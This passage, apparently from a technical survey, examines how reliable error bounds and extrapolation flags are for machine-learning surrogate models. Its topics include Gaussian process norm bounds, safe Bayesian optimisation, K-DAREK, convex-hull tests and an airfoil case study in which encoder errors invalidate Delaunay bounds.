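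where R measures the size of the noise and λ̄ is the larger of λ and 1. B is the assumption about smoothness. Every kernel defines a space of functions, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), and assigns each of them a norm, which is large for functions that are tall or that vary quickly by the kernel's standards. The true function must belong to the space, and its norm must be at most B.

The proof assumes that the user has the right kernel, so Fiedler and colleagues tested what happens with the wrong one. They generated 50 functions on the interval from −1 to 1. For each function they drew 10,000 training sets of 50 noisy points, computed the band around the prediction, and checked whether the function stayed inside the band at all 1,000 inputs on a grid.

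With the correct kernel, no function left its band. The same was true when the functions had a length-scale of 0.5 and the model used 0.2. When the true length-scale was 0.2 and the model used 0.5, some functions left their bands more often than the guaranteed limit δ. Of the 50 functions, 2 exceeded the limit at δ = 10%, 6 at 1%, 12 at 0.1% and 13 at 0.01%. The count rises because a smaller δ is a stricter limit. The other 37 functions stayed within even the strictest limit, so an engineer who tried a handful of cases could easily have missed the problem. The wrong length-scale also lowered the multiplier β slightly, from 4.20 to 3.88 at δ = 10%.

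The usual way of generating test functions would have hidden these violations. Researchers commonly pick random centres, put a kernel-shaped bump at each, and add the bumps up. When Fiedler and colleagues generated functions this way, none violated the guarantee. Violations appeared only when they combined a set of building-block functions (an orthonormal basis of the space) with random weights. The theorem covers every function in the space, but a method of generating test functions may produce only certain shapes, and a bound can hold in every test on those shapes and still fail on others.

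These results suggest erring towards a short length-scale. The 2021 paper includes a proposition that the bound then remains valid "without change", but this needs correcting because the same function can have a larger norm under a shorter length-scale, by a factor of up to (ℓ_true/ℓ_model)^(d/2) for d inputs. With a true length-scale of 0.5 and a model length-scale of 0.2, the factor is at most 1.6 for one input but can reach about 10 for five, so B may have to increase too.

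The paper also offers a bound that allows for a wrong kernel, provided the user knows how far the true kernel can differ from the assumed one. In the same experiment, this bound contained every function every time, but its average width was about 95. The example function that the paper plots has a norm of 2, and the kernel has a height of 1, so the function's values must lie between −2 and 2 and a band 95 wide is too loose to be useful.

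### Safe Bayesian optimisation

The problem has received most attention in safe Bayesian optimisation, where a broken bound can damage equipment. Bayesian optimisation searches for the best settings of an expensive system by fitting a model, usually a Gaussian process, to the trials so far and using it to choose the next one. In the safe version, every trial must score above a threshold, for instance so that a robot doesn't break. The best-known algorithm, SafeOpt, tries only settings whose lower bound on the score is above the threshold. Engineers and doctors have used SafeOpt and its variants to tune controllers and deep brain stimulation.

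Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) found in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that, to the best of their knowledge, all implementations had replaced the proven multiplier β with a rule of thumb, which voids the safety guarantee. They restored the proper multiplier, but the guarantee still depended on B, a numerical upper bound on an RKHS norm, which they consider very hard to derive from what engineers know about a system. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) reports that setting B too low leads to significant safety violations. It concludes that nobody can currently ensure the safety of SafeOpt-type algorithms in practice while their safety depends on such a bound.

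Their alternative, LoSBO, uses the Gaussian process only to decide which safe trial looks most promising. It determines which trials are safe using a Lipschitz constant, L. If a trial at x gave the result y, and the noise never exceeds ε, then the score at x′ is at least y − ε − L · |x − x′|, and the algorithm may try x′ if this bound is above the threshold. An engineer can at least interpret L, because it has units, such as points of performance per volt. But Fiedler and colleagues assume that L is known, and *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) argues that estimating it is about as hard as estimating the norm.

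That paper and *PACSBO* (2024) instead estimate the norm from the data during the search. *PACSBO* notes that too low a limit can lead to unsafe trials, while too high a limit makes the search overly cautious. The 2025 paper deliberately overestimates the norm and proves that the resulting algorithm is safe with high probability. The hidden bump limits any such proof, because two functions that produce the same data also produce the same estimate, however different their norms are. A guarantee for an estimated norm therefore needs an assumption that rules out badly behaved functions or makes them improbable.

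### K-DAREK

K-DAREK, by Ataei and colleagues, computes a Lipschitz-based bound for a neural network. The network first processes each input number separately, using a small network with a controlled slope, and sums the outputs to form features. It then uses splines, which are smooth curves made of polynomial pieces joined at points called knots, to turn the features into a prediction. K-DAREK takes its knots from the training data.

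**How errors pass through the stages.** Suppose the true function also consists of two stages, h₁ followed by h₂, which the network approximates by ĥ₁ and ĥ₂. Feeding the approximate features into the true second stage gives an intermediate value, h₂(ĥ₁(x)), and the triangle inequality then yields

|f(x) − f̂(x)| ≤ L₂ · u₁(x) + u₂(ĥ₁(x))

Here u₁ and u₂ are bounds on the errors of the two stages, and L₂ is the Lipschitz constant of the second stage. If the features are wrong by at most 0.1, the second stage amplifies changes by at most a factor of 3, and its own error is at most 0.2, then the total error is at most 3 × 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.5.

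The first-stage bound multiplies each input's distance to its nearest knot by a slope limit and adds up the results. The nearest knot can differ between inputs, so with knots at (0, 0) and (1, 1), a query at (0, 1) has a distance of zero in this stage, even though neither knot has that combination of inputs. Only the second stage can allow for the new combination. Its bound grows with the distances between the features and nearby knots, and includes the network's known errors at those knots.

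The calculation needs more than one constant. K-DAREK divides L equally between two stages, giving each a constant of √L, but the true function may not split into two stages with these constants. The cubic splines also need a bound on the fourth derivative, which is harder to estimate from scattered points than a slope.

**Violation rates.** One experiment gave each neural-network method about 200 adjustable parameters and 1,000 training points from the function cos x. K-DAREK had no violations, while a Gaussian process with an interval of three standard deviations missed the true value at 36% of the test points. The average bound was 2.07 for K-DAREK and 0.02 for the Gaussian process. Since cos x stays between −1 and 1, a prediction in that range can never be wrong by more than 2, so K-DAREK's average bound ruled out no possible error. The Gaussian process's predictions were accurate, but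 its stated errors were too small.

On six real data sets, including concrete strength and house prices, K-DAREK had no violations on five and a violation rate of 0.75% on the sixth, red wine quality. The Gaussian process did nearly as well, with rates between 0.05% and 1.66%. Ataei and colleagues point out that a low violation rate does not mean a bound is tight, because any wide enough bound will have a low rate.

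They also set the constant too low on purpose. They trained and tested the network on the function 10 cos x with some added noise, using the full estimated constant, half of it and a tenth of it.

| Share of the estimated constant | Average bound | Violations | Typical prediction error (RMSE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8.98 | 1.5% | 0.583 |
| 50% | 2.32 | 6.6% | 0.582 |
| 10% | 0.52 | 44.5% | 0.582 |

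They attribute the 1.5% in the first row to the noise. The last column hardly changes, so an engineer who checked only the accuracy of the predictions would see no difference between a bound that nearly always holds and one that fails almost half the time. The smaller bounds would even look like an improvement. Halving the constant did so little damage here because the full bound is loose, and a tighter bound would tolerate less error in the constant.

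In a test similar to the hidden bump, Ataei and colleagues added a bump of height 10, centred at zero, to five simple functions and removed all training data between −3 and 3. K-DAREK's bounds held throughout the gap and averaged between 7 and 37. The bounds from SNGP and DUE, two networks that end in an approximate Gaussian process, missed the true value at 54% to 98% of the points there.

The gap hid only part of this bump. The bump has the form 10 exp(−x²/8), so at the edges of the gap it is still 3.2 high and has a slope of 2.4, about 80% of its maximum slope. An estimate from the remaining data could therefore come close to the right constant. The standard Gaussian process had no violations for four of the five functions, and for one of those four its average bound was just 0.57. It can only have done this by reconstructing most of the bump from its flanks. A narrower bump would not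 have shown in the data and would have tested every method harder.

The constant did come out too low in a more realistic task, predicting the position of a face in a photograph. Ataei and colleagues attribute the violations of the error bound partly to places where the true function varied faster than the estimate allowed, and partly to labeling mistakes.

### Choosing a safer constant

It is best to get a constant from knowledge that does not come from the training data. Ataei and colleagues could derive L for a driving simulation from the equations of motion because they had written those equations themselves. Such a constant is valid wherever the equations are. There is no comparable formula for a car's drag as a function of its shape.

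**Extreme-value estimates.** If engineers can evaluate the function wherever they like, they can measure slopes between many random pairs of nearby points, record the largest slope in each batch, and fit a distribution with a finite upper end to these maxima. That upper end is the estimate of L. It can lie above every measured slope, which helps because the largest measured slope tends to be too low. The method assumes that the steepest regions are large enough for the random pairs to hit them, or at least that slopes approach the maximum in a regular way. A narrow spike satisfies neither condition. Many engineering data sets also lack the close pairs this method needs, because engineers rarely run two almost identical simulations.

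**Safety factors.** A cruder remedy is to multiply the estimate by a fixed number. In the triangle, a factor of 2 would have raised the bound from 0.625 to 1.25, just above the error of 1.125. A bump twice as tall gives an error of 2.625, so the same factor would have been too small. Any choice of factor assumes a limit on how far off the estimate can be, and usually nobody has checked that assumption. The factor also widens the bound everywhere, including where the estimate was fine, so engineers who act on the bound will run more unnecessary simulations. For a Gaussian process, the equivalent is to use a shorter length-scale than the fitted one, and a larger B if the bound uses B.

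### The Delaunay Density Diagnostic

A constant estimated from data is more credible if the data are dense enough to show the function's features. *Data-driven geometric scale detection via Delaunay interpolation* (Gillette and Kur, 2022) proposes a test for this that doesn't require L or γ. The test relies on the error of Delaunay interpolation falling with the square of the spacing once the points resolve the function. The true error is unknown, so the test tracks how much the predictions change as points are added.

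1. Choose a fixed set of query points well inside the data.
2. Take a small random part of the data set and compute the Delaunay prediction at every query point.
3. Add randomly chosen points until the average spacing has shrunk by a factor b, for example 1.2. With d inputs this takes about b^d times as many points.
4. Compute the predictions again and record the root-mean-square change.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, and after each round calculate the rate r = log_b(previous change / latest change).

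If the error is proportional to the square of the spacing, each change is the previous one divided by b², so r is about 2. With b = 1.2, the change might fall from 0.144 to 0.1. If the function's features are indistinguishable from random noise at the sampled points, new points keep changing the predictions by about the same amount, and r is about 0. Repeating the procedure with different random orders shows how much the rate depends on chance.

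Gillette and Kur applied the test to two sets of about 13,000 simulations of nuclear fusion experiments, with five inputs each. The rate came close to 2 only when they used all the data. With fewer simulations, real features of the function could be mistaken for noise. This is a reason to be cautious about Chang and colleagues' suggestion that a bound computed from part of a data set may be good enough for the whole.

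A rate of 2 can also be misleading. The Ackley function, a standard test problem, is a wide bowl covered in ripples about one unit apart. Gillette and Kur found that when the points are more than 5 units apart, the rate matches that of a resolved function, because the points capture the bowl and the ripples hardly matter at that scale. The rate drops when the spacing is comparable to the ripples, and recovers only once the points are about 0.1 apart. An engineer whose points are more than 5 units apart might therefore trust the rate and estimate a γ that fits the bowl but is far too small for the ripples.

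The test works best with evenly spread points and at most about ten inputs. It averages over all query points, so a bump inside a single simplex would barely affect the rate. It also covers only the region where the query points lie, so a rate of 2 for the Fastbacks is no evidence about the Estatebacks. The engineers would have to simulate a good number of Estatebacks before they could repeat the test for them.

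## Flags for inputs outside the training data

A smoothness constant estimated from Fastbacks may be wrong for Estatebacks, so an engineer would want a warning when a new car lies outside the training data. An extrapolation flag gives this warning when the car's inputs fall outside a boundary, usually the convex hull, which is the smallest convex region that contains all training inputs. With two input variables, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the plotted training points.

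### The convex hull test

A point z is inside the hull if it is a weighted average of training inputs with no negative weights. The test therefore looks for weights that satisfy

w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ = z, w₁ + … + wₙ = 1, every wᵢ ≥ 0

This is a linear program with nothing to maximise, since the solver only has to find out whether such weights exist. Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda (2020) explain in *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* that this is much easier than computing the faces of the hull. Their printed formula omits the condition wᵢ ≥ 0, so copying it will give wrong answers. For the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), the weights −1, 1 and 1 would wrongly place the point (1, 1) inside.

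If no valid weights exist, there is some direction in which z lies farther out than every training point. At (1, 1), the two inputs sum to 2, but in the training data their sum is never more than 1. Checking each input's range separately would not flag this point, because both values lie between 0 and 1.

**The extrapolation residual.** The projection of z is the one point ẑ in the hull that is closest to z. A solver finds ẑ by choosing the weights that minimise the squared distance to z. The extrapolation residual is the distance |z − ẑ|, which is zero for every point inside the hull. For z = (1, 1), the projection is (0.5, 0.5) and the residual is 0.71.

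DelaunaySparse uses its prediction at ẑ for z as well, so by the triangle inequality the error is at most

|f(z) − f̂(ẑ)| ≤ |f(ẑ) − f̂(ẑ)| + L · |z − ẑ|

The Delaunay bound for points inside the hull bounds the first part. The second part has a factor of L rather than 2L because only the true function changes between ẑ and z. A neural network's prediction changes too, so the engineer has to add that change to the bound.

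In the earlier example, f = x² + y², the steepest slope inside the triangle is 2. At (0.5, 0.5) the interpolant gives 1, and Waldron's formula limits the error there to 0.5. The point (1, 1) projects onto (0.5, 0.5) with a residual of 0.707, so the bound is 0.5 + 2 · 0.707 ≈ 1.91, and the error is 1. The point (2, 2) also projects onto (0.5, 0.5), with a residual of 2.12, so the bound is 4.74, but the error is 7. The residual is correct at both points, but the bound fails at (2, 2) because L = 2 is too small outside the triangle.

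Chang and colleagues consider projection reasonable when the residual is small but warn of extremely large errors when it is large. They recommend the residual as a diagnostic for any kind of model. *Design Strategies and Approximation Methods for High-Performance Computing Variability Management* (2022) instead proposes adding training points until the hull covers the whole region of interest. If that region is a box, with a separate range for each input, the hull covers it only if every corner is a training point. That takes 32 simulations for five inputs, 2,048 for 11 and more than a million for 20.

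### What models predict outside the hull

A ReLU network is made of linear pieces, and the outermost pieces extend indefinitely, so the network continues in straight lines beyond its training data. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra et al., 2026) gives the example of a network trained on x² between −3 and 3. Its slope at the right-hand edge is about 6, so beyond that edge it predicts roughly 6x − 9. At x = 6 it predicts about 27, but the true value is 36, and the error keeps growing as x increases.

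Other networks fail differently. A network with sigmoid units, whose outputs are bounded above and below, levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. A network with GELU units, a smooth variant of ReLU common in language models, returned about 1,100 at x = 200, where the true value is 40,000.

Far from the training data, the predictions of many kernel models return to the average training output. In a Gaussian process, this happens because the kernel values κ(x) approach zero. The posterior spread grows at first but can't exceed √κ(x, x), so it levels off while the error may keep growing. Chang and colleagues call the return to the mean a conservative choice that can still produce very large errors. Thin-plate splines have a kernel that grows with distance, and their predictions can diverge instead.

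Rocha and colleagues also discuss experiments by Kang and colleagues on networks with high-dimensional inputs, such as images. As the inputs became less familiar, the networks' predictions drifted towards a constant close to the best single guess for the training data. Rocha and colleagues consider this in some respects more dangerous than a diverging prediction, because a plausible middling value arouses less suspicion.

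A network may also extrapolate, but not far enough. In *A numerical study into neural network surrogate model performance for uncertainty propagation*, Wade and Teferra (2026) used a neural network to predict temperatures in a heated plate. The hottest training case reached 766 K. One test case reached 783 K, 17 K higher, but the network's prediction exceeded the training maximum by only 5.7 K.

### Gaps inside the hull

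The flag misses gaps in the data. Suppose all the training inputs lie on a ring of radius 1. The centre is halfway between any two opposite points, so it is inside the hull and its residual is zero, even though every training input is a distance of 1 away from it.

If the true function is 5(1 − x² − y²), it is zero everywhere on the ring, so the interpolant predicts zero at the centre, where the true value is 5. The slope between any two training points is also zero, so an engineer who estimates L from the data gets an incorrect error bound of zero without triggering any flag. With the correct L of 10, the simple bound 2L · d(x) would be 20 at the centre, because d(x) grows inside the ring and equals 1 there.

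Any data set with separate clusters has gaps inside its convex hull. If an engineer trains a surrogate on Fastbacks and Estatebacks, a shape with every measurement halfway between a training Fastback and a training Estateback lies inside the hull, even if nobody has simulated anything like it.

### Why almost everything is outside in high dimensions

The hull test can also make the opposite error and flag an ordinary input. A point is outside the hull if it lies farther out than all the training points in even one direction, and each additional input variable creates more directions in which this can happen.

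Chang and colleagues spread training points evenly over a box and drew random test points from the same box. With 16,384 training points and 11 inputs, about 30% of the test points fell inside the training points' hull. A hull check would have flagged the other 70%, although the distribution had not meaningfully shifted. Chang and colleagues suggest that adding more training points becomes impractical at about eight inputs.

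Barbiero and colleagues point out a more basic problem with small data sets. If there are fewer training points than dimensions, the hull has no volume, and almost every new point lies outside it. This would happen with the 3,252 Fastbacks if engineers described each car by its mesh coordinates, because a detailed mesh has far more coordinates than that.

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that above about 100 dimensions, new points almost never fall inside the convex hull of any data set of realistic size. They conclude that hull membership is a poor indicator of how well a model will perform, since neural networks do well on points outside the hull.

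They tested this on photographs, using features from a network trained on ImageNet. With about a million training images and 10 randomly chosen features, 90% of the test images were inside the hull. The share fell to 26% with 20 features and 1% with 30.

**The Bárány and Füredi threshold.** Balestriero and colleagues also rely on a 1988 theorem by Bárány and Füredi about N random points in a d-dimensional ball. As they state it, for large d a new point almost certainly falls inside the convex hull of those points if N is above 2^(d/2)/d, and outside it if N is below. For d = 100, the threshold is about 10¹³ points.

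This misstates the theorem, which concerns whether all N points are corners of their own convex hull. That fails as soon as one point falls inside the hull of the others, which happens with far fewer points than the hull needs to enclose most new points. *A note on volume thresholds for random polytopes* (Chakraborti, Tkocz and Vritsiou, 2020) lists how many points are needed to enclose most of the volume. For a ball, N must be about d^(d/2), or 10¹⁰⁰ points for d = 100. For a cube, N must be about 2.139^d, or 10³³ points for the same d, a result that goes back to *Volumes Spanned by Random Points in the Hypercube* (Dyer, Furedi and McDiarmid).

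The correction strengthens the case for near-universal extrapolation. But these formulas describe what happens as d grows without limit, so engineers shouldn't use them to plan a data set with a moderate number of inputs. For a cube with 11 inputs, the formula gives about 4,300 points, but in the experiment by Chang and colleagues, nearly four times as many still left 70% of the test points outside.

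### Low-dimensional data and latent spaces

Balestriero and colleagues show in simulations that if the data lie in a flat four-dimensional subspace, the hull behaves as it would in four dimensions, however many coordinates each point has. They also show that if the data lie on a curve that winds through many dimensions, new points on the curve still tend to fall outside the hull, even though one number is enough to locate any point on it.

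Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) argues in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* that a test for inputs outside the training data should use the single variable behind the features, not the features themselves. In his example, two features respond to one variable, each most strongly at a different value. As the variable moves from one training value to another, the pair of features traces an arc. The convex hull of the two training points is the straight line segment between them, so every point on the arc between its ends is outside the hull, even though the variable's value there is between the two training values.

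He then trained image classifiers and compressed the 128 features in their last hidden layer. Four to eight numbers were enough to preserve the classifiers' accuracy, and almost all test images fell inside the hull in this compressed space. The space does have to be small, as Yousefzadeh reports in *Over-parameterization* (2022) that test images still lie outside the hull in a 64-dimensional feature space.

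The two sides mostly agree on the facts and disagree about which space matters. Compressing inputs into a small latent space can move a point from outside the hull to inside it, which is a problem for engineers. Balestriero and colleagues took all the corners of a high-dimensional cube, each of which is outside the hull of the others, and reduced them to two dimensions with eight standard methods. In the results, many corners appear to be surrounded by others. A lack of flags in latent space may therefore only mean that the encoder has removed the difference between an input and the training data. The same doubt applies to the airfoil pictures of Chang and colleagues.

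Another option is to use the size of the residual instead of a yes-or-no flag. Yousefzadeh describes the extent of extrapolation in image classification as "significant yet limited", and a threshold on the residual would let through points that are only just outside the hull. It would still miss gaps in the training data inside the hull, where the residual is always zero. The result would also depend on units, because changing one input from metres to millimetres can greatly change the residual without affecting hull membership.

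### Other definitions of the covered region

Several alternatives draw the boundary elsewhere. The ring is a convenient way to compare them.

| Method | What it treats as covered | Usual threshold | Centre of the ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range check | The box formed by each input's training range | None | Covered |
| Convex hull | All weighted averages of training inputs | None | Covered |
| Enlarged hull | Everything within a distance ε of the hull | ε, chosen by the user | Covered |
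| Leverage | An ellipsoid around the average training input | A multiple of the average leverage | Covered |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | A ball around each training input | A percentile of distances for held-out inputs | Not covered if the balls have a radius below 1 |
| Density estimate | Places with enough training inputs nearby | A percentile of densities for held-out inputs | Not covered if the estimate smooths over short distances only |

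Leverage comes from linear regression, and chemists often use it to decide which molecules a model applies to. For an input x, written as a list that starts with a 1, it is

h(x) = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x

where the rows of X are the training inputs in the same form. It measures how far x is from the average training input, relative to how widely the data spread in that direction. The centre of the ring is the average training input, so it has the lowest leverage of any point.

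Nearest-neighbour distance does detect the gap, but someone has to choose the radius of the balls around the training points. If the radius is too small, the region they cover breaks into separate pieces and ordinary inputs fall between them. Adding input variables makes this worse, because typical distances between points grow. A density estimate requires the same choice when setting its smoothing width.

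*An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (Zhu and Burer, 2025) compares such regions for optimization over a learned model's predictions, where a missed failure is especially likely. For example, an engineer who searches for the shape with the lowest predicted drag will tend to find one whose drag the surrogate underestimates. The search can follow a downward linear trend in the predictions far outside the data, where the true drag has started to rise. Restricting the search to a region covered by the data limits this error.

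Zhu and Burer's comparison includes isolation forests, which split the data at random values until each point is alone. Unusual points need few splits, so the method treats an input as covered if isolating it takes more than a chosen number of splits. Zhu and Burer themselves propose taking the convex hull of inputs and outputs together. A design must then be a weighted average of training inputs, and its predicted output must match the same weighted average of the training outputs. In their tests, predictions were routinely closer to the truth for designs found this way than for designs found with the other regions.

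### Thresholds and false alarms

The plain hull has no threshold to adjust, so the engineer can measure its false-alarm rate but can't set it. The rate depends on the number of input variables and on the number and arrangement of the training points. The engineer measures it as the fraction of familiar held-out inputs that fall outside the hull. With an enlarged hull, the engineer can lower the rate by raising ε, but can't tell from ε alone what the rate will be.

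Setting the threshold at a percentile of the warning score lets the engineer choose how often familiar inputs are flagged. *Continually learning neural-operator surrogate for three-dimensional airborne electromagnetic Bayesian inversion* (2026) describes a surrogate for surveys that measure the ground's electrical conductivity from the air. Its warning score is the disagreement among five networks, and any measurement that scores above the 95th percentile of the validation data goes to the full solver. If the surrogate is accurate on familiar measurements, about 5% of them therefore go to the full solver unnecessarily.

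The same method works for residuals, nearest-neighbour distances and densities. The percentile has to come from held-out inputs, because every training input is at distance zero from itself. The percentile is only an estimate, so with 100 held-out inputs, a threshold intended to flag 5% of inputs could easily flag 3% or 7%.

A common rule flags any case whose leverage is more than three times the average leverage of the training data. The rule's false-alarm rate depends on the number of input variables. If the inputs follow a normal distribution and there are many training points, it flags about 1.8% of cases from the training distribution with two input variables and about 0.04% with ten.

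None of these rates shows how many failures the flag will catch. *Knowledge-Constrained Shape Optimization with a Mixture-of-Experts Neural Operator for High-Confidence Design* (2026) gives an example in which a distance threshold worked as intended. In the encoder's feature space, a familiar type of sedan was 35.1 from its nearest training car and passed, while a sedan from a new family was 49.2 away and was flagged. Somebody would have to simulate the second car to learn whether the surrogate was wrong about it.

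### Geometry instead of error

The hull test uses only the inputs, so two functions sampled at the same training inputs always get the same flags. Rocha and colleagues point out that a ReLU network trained on |x| extrapolates it almost perfectly, because |x| is made of straight lines. If the training inputs run from −3 to 3, then x = 6 has a residual of 3 whether the function is |x| or x², but the network's error there is close to zero for |x| and about 9 for x².

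Wade and Teferra compared two flags on a heat problem with four random inputs, few enough for the hull test to be practical. One flag marked test cases outside the hull of the training inputs. The other marked cases whose predicted peak temperature was higher than any the network predicted for its training data. The temperature flag was strongly associated with large errors, but cases outside the hull did not necessarily have them.

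The second flag depends on how the model behaves outside its training data. It worked here because the network's predictions rose at least part of the way towards the extreme temperatures. A Gaussian process whose predictions return to the mean far from its training data would not trigger the flag there, however large the error.

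## When the encoder misplaces the input

All the distances described so far assume that the numbers representing an input are correct. That is reasonable when an engineer measures a car's roof angle and height. But when a neural network computes the numbers from a picture, it can get them wrong, and then the nearest training point, the simplex and the hull test are all computed for the wrong point. Chang and colleagues ran into this problem when they applied their bounds to pictures of airfoils in a 2025 case study in the *Journal of Computational Physics*.

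### The airfoil study

The task was to predict an airfoil's lift-to-drag ratio from a picture of its cross-section. For *CNN-based aerodynamics parameters prediction method*, Liu, Li and Lu took about 1,600 airfoils from a public database and calculated their ratios at different angles to the oncoming air, which gave 6,837 pairs of picture and ratio. They used Xflr5, a fast program with a simplified model of the flow, so errors here are differences from Xflr5's results, not from those of a detailed simulation.

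Each picture has 128 × 128 = 16,384 pixels, far too many inputs for Delaunay interpolation. Chang and colleagues therefore trained an autoencoder, a network in which an encoder turns the picture into a code and a decoder redraws the picture from that code. Training makes the redrawn picture, or reconstruction, as similar as possible to the original. Training does not use the lift-to-drag ratio, so the encoder keeps whatever helps to redraw the pixels, whether or not it affects lift and drag.

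The team then predicted the ratio from the code in four ways, using Delaunay interpolation, a Gaussian process, a thin-plate spline and a ReLU network. They used 5,553 pairs for training, 616 for validation and 668 for testing. They tried codes of two, four, six and eight numbers and chose four, the smallest size for which the Delaunay bounds appeared to hold on the validation data.

With this code, the relative errors on the validation data were around 0.01, or 1%, and 98% of the validation codes lay inside the convex hull of the training codes. The bounds held almost everywhere. (Chang and colleagues mention an occasional violation in one passage and report none in another.)

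On the test data, only 46% of the codes lay inside the hull. The errors rose to about 0.2 and regularly exceeded the bounds. The table gives the averages.

| Method | Error, all test pictures | Bound, all test pictures | Error, inside the hull | Bound, inside the hull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaunay | 0.21 | 20.04 | 0.20 | 20.77 |
| Gaussian process | 17.38 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Thin-plate spline | 0.23 | 12.87 | 0.18 | 6.08 |
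| ReLU network | 0.21 | none | 0.19 | none |

The Gaussian process had an average error of 17.38 and an average bound of 0.01. Inside the hull it was as accurate as the other methods, so its average error outside must have been about 32. Chang and colleagues think that the ratio changes too abruptly in the latent space for a kernel suited to smooth functions. Numerical problems may also have contributed, because when many training codes lie close together, a Gaussian process can fit them with huge positive and negative terms that cancel at the training codes but not beyond them.

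### Averages that hide violations

The Delaunay bound often failed, even though its average was 95 times the average error. Anyone who saw only these two averages would conclude that the bound was much too cautious.

A few very large bounds can produce such an average. Suppose 100 predictions each have an error of 0.2, and the bound is 0.1 for 80 of them and 100 for the other 20. The average bound is then 20.08, about 100 times the average error, but 80% of the bounds are violated.

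If the average bound is below the average error, as it was for the Gaussian process, at least one bound must have failed, but an average bound above the average error proves only that at least one held. The averages therefore can't show how often the bounds failed, and Chang and colleagues show the violations in a scatter plot without counting them. They report that most of the Delaunay interpolant's average error came from predictions with a bound close to zero, so an engineer who simulated only the airfoils with large bounds would have accepted these predictions.

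The hull test would not have helped much either. The average Delaunay error was 0.20 inside the hull, which implies about 0.22 outside. The average bound was slightly lower outside the hull, at about 19.4, even though the formula adds a term there for the distance to the hull.

### Three test pictures

To find the cause, Chang and colleagues compared each of three test pictures with its reconstruction and with the training pictures that the Delaunay interpolant had used for the prediction.

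Of the pictures that lay inside the hull and violated the bound, the one with the largest error had a reconstruction that looked almost nothing like the original. The reconstruction closely resembled the five training pictures at the corners of the simplex. The encoder had placed an unfamiliar airfoil among familiar ones of a different shape. The prediction was probably reasonable for the airfoil in the reconstruction, and the bound was small because the neighbouring training pictures fitted that airfoil well. Nothing flagged the picture, so the failure was silent.

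Another picture had the largest error among the violations outside the hull. Its reconstruction had roughly the right shape but the wrong tilt, and an odd distortion at the upper right that appeared in none of the training pictures used. The hull test did flag this picture, and the bound was high but still below the actual error.

Among the pictures that satisfied the bound, the one with the smallest error had a reconstruction with about the right tilt and a somewhat similar upper surface, but the shape had clearly changed. So even the best prediction came from an imperfect code.

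For comparison, they showed two validation pictures, one with its code inside the hull and one with its code outside. Both reconstructions were very accurate, so a code outside the hull is not necessarily bad.

Chang and colleagues conclude that the bounds failed because the encoder did not generalise to the test pictures. The three pictures were picked for their extreme results, so they cannot show how common the problem was, but the table supports the same conclusion. For test codes inside the hull, four quite different methods using the same codes had nearly the same error, between 0.18 and 0.20. Almost all the validation codes also lay inside this hull, but their Delaunay error was only around 0.01. Poor interpolation could explain the difference only if the test codes fell in much sparser parts of the hull.

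This also makes it less useful to compare a network with the Delaunay interpolant, the check that Chang and colleagues recommend for finding badly trained networks. If both predictions start from the same wrong code, they can agree closely and both be wrong.

The study does not explain why the test pictures differed so much from the validation pictures. The way the team split the data may be the reason. There are more than four pictures per airfoil on average, so a random choice of validation pictures would leave most of their airfoils in the training data at other angles. If the test pictures showed airfoils that were missing from the training data, they would have been harder to encode. The team also used validation performance to decide when to stop training the autoencoder and how long to make the code, which makes the validation results look somewhat better than they should. An engineer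 can avoid the first problem by holding out whole airfoils instead of single pictures.

### Encoder error and interpolation error

Let F(y) be the true ratio for a picture y, R(y) its code, and h the interpolant, so that the prediction is h(R(y)). Let g be the ideal function of the code, the best rule anyone could use to turn codes into ratios. By the triangle inequality,

|F(y) − h(R(y))| ≤ |F(y) − g(R(y))| + |g(R(y)) − h(R(y))|

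The difference between F(y) and g(R(y)) is the encoder error. It remains even if the engineer knows g perfectly, because the code lacks something that affects the ratio. The difference between g(R(y)) and h(R(y)) is the interpolation error, which arises because the engineer knows g only at the training codes.

The Delaunay bound covers only the interpolation error. It depends only on the training codes, their ratios and the new code, so two pictures with the same code get the same bound, however different their true ratios are.

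The bound can be correct for the interpolation error but useless for the total error. Suppose pictures differ only in the airfoil's thickness t and the bend of its tail s, and the true ratio (in arbitrary units) is t + s. All the training airfoils have straight tails, so s = 0, and an encoder that keeps only t loses nothing on the training data. The ideal function is g(t) = t, which the interpolant reproduces exactly, and the bound is zero because a straight line has no curvature.

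Suppose a new airfoil has t = 0.5 and s = 0.2. Its code is 0.5, in the middle of the training codes, so the hull test does not flag it. The prediction is 0.5 and the bound is still zero, but the true value is 0.7. Neither more training airfoils with straight tails nor a better estimate of γ would reveal the problem.

### Why adding 0.2 repaired the bounds

Chang and colleagues noticed that where the Delaunay bound was close to zero, the true error exceeded it by about 0.2. When they added 0.2 to every bound, the bounds fitted the errors closely again.

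Splitting the error into encoder error and interpolation error explains why. Where the bound is near zero, interpolation should contribute almost nothing, so nearly all the error should come from the encoder. Adding 0.2 to the bound accounts for this encoder error, assuming it is at most about 0.2 for every picture. In the bent-tail example, the same addition would correct the bound for every airfoil with a bend between −0.2 and 0.2.

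But the team could find the 0.2 correction only because they had the true ratios of the test pictures. On the validation data the errors were around 0.01, so an engineer who estimated the encoder error there would have added almost nothing to the bounds. The correction also fits only this shift. If the next batch of airfoils had tails with a bend of 0.5, every bound that started near zero would still be too small by 0.3 after adding 0.2.

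The repaired bound is also less useful. It can never fall below 20%, even for a familiar airfoil that the encoder represents well.

### Codes of two, six and eight numbers

When the encoder represented each input with only two numbers, the Delaunay bounds already failed on the validation data. Predictions with smaller bounds tended to have larger errors. The errors were roughly three times as large as with longer codes, and adding training data did not reduce them.

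Chang and colleagues infer that two numbers cannot represent all the important features of the airfoils, so airfoils with different ratios can get nearly the same code. If one has a ratio of 20 and the other a ratio of 60, any single prediction is wrong by at least 20 for one of them. The team could detect this before using the model because it affected familiar airfoils, whose true ratios they knew.

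With codes of six and eight numbers, the bounds mostly held on the validation data but were looser. On the test data, every code lay far outside the hull. A hull test would have flagged all 668 pictures, preventing silent failures but leaving no predictions to use.

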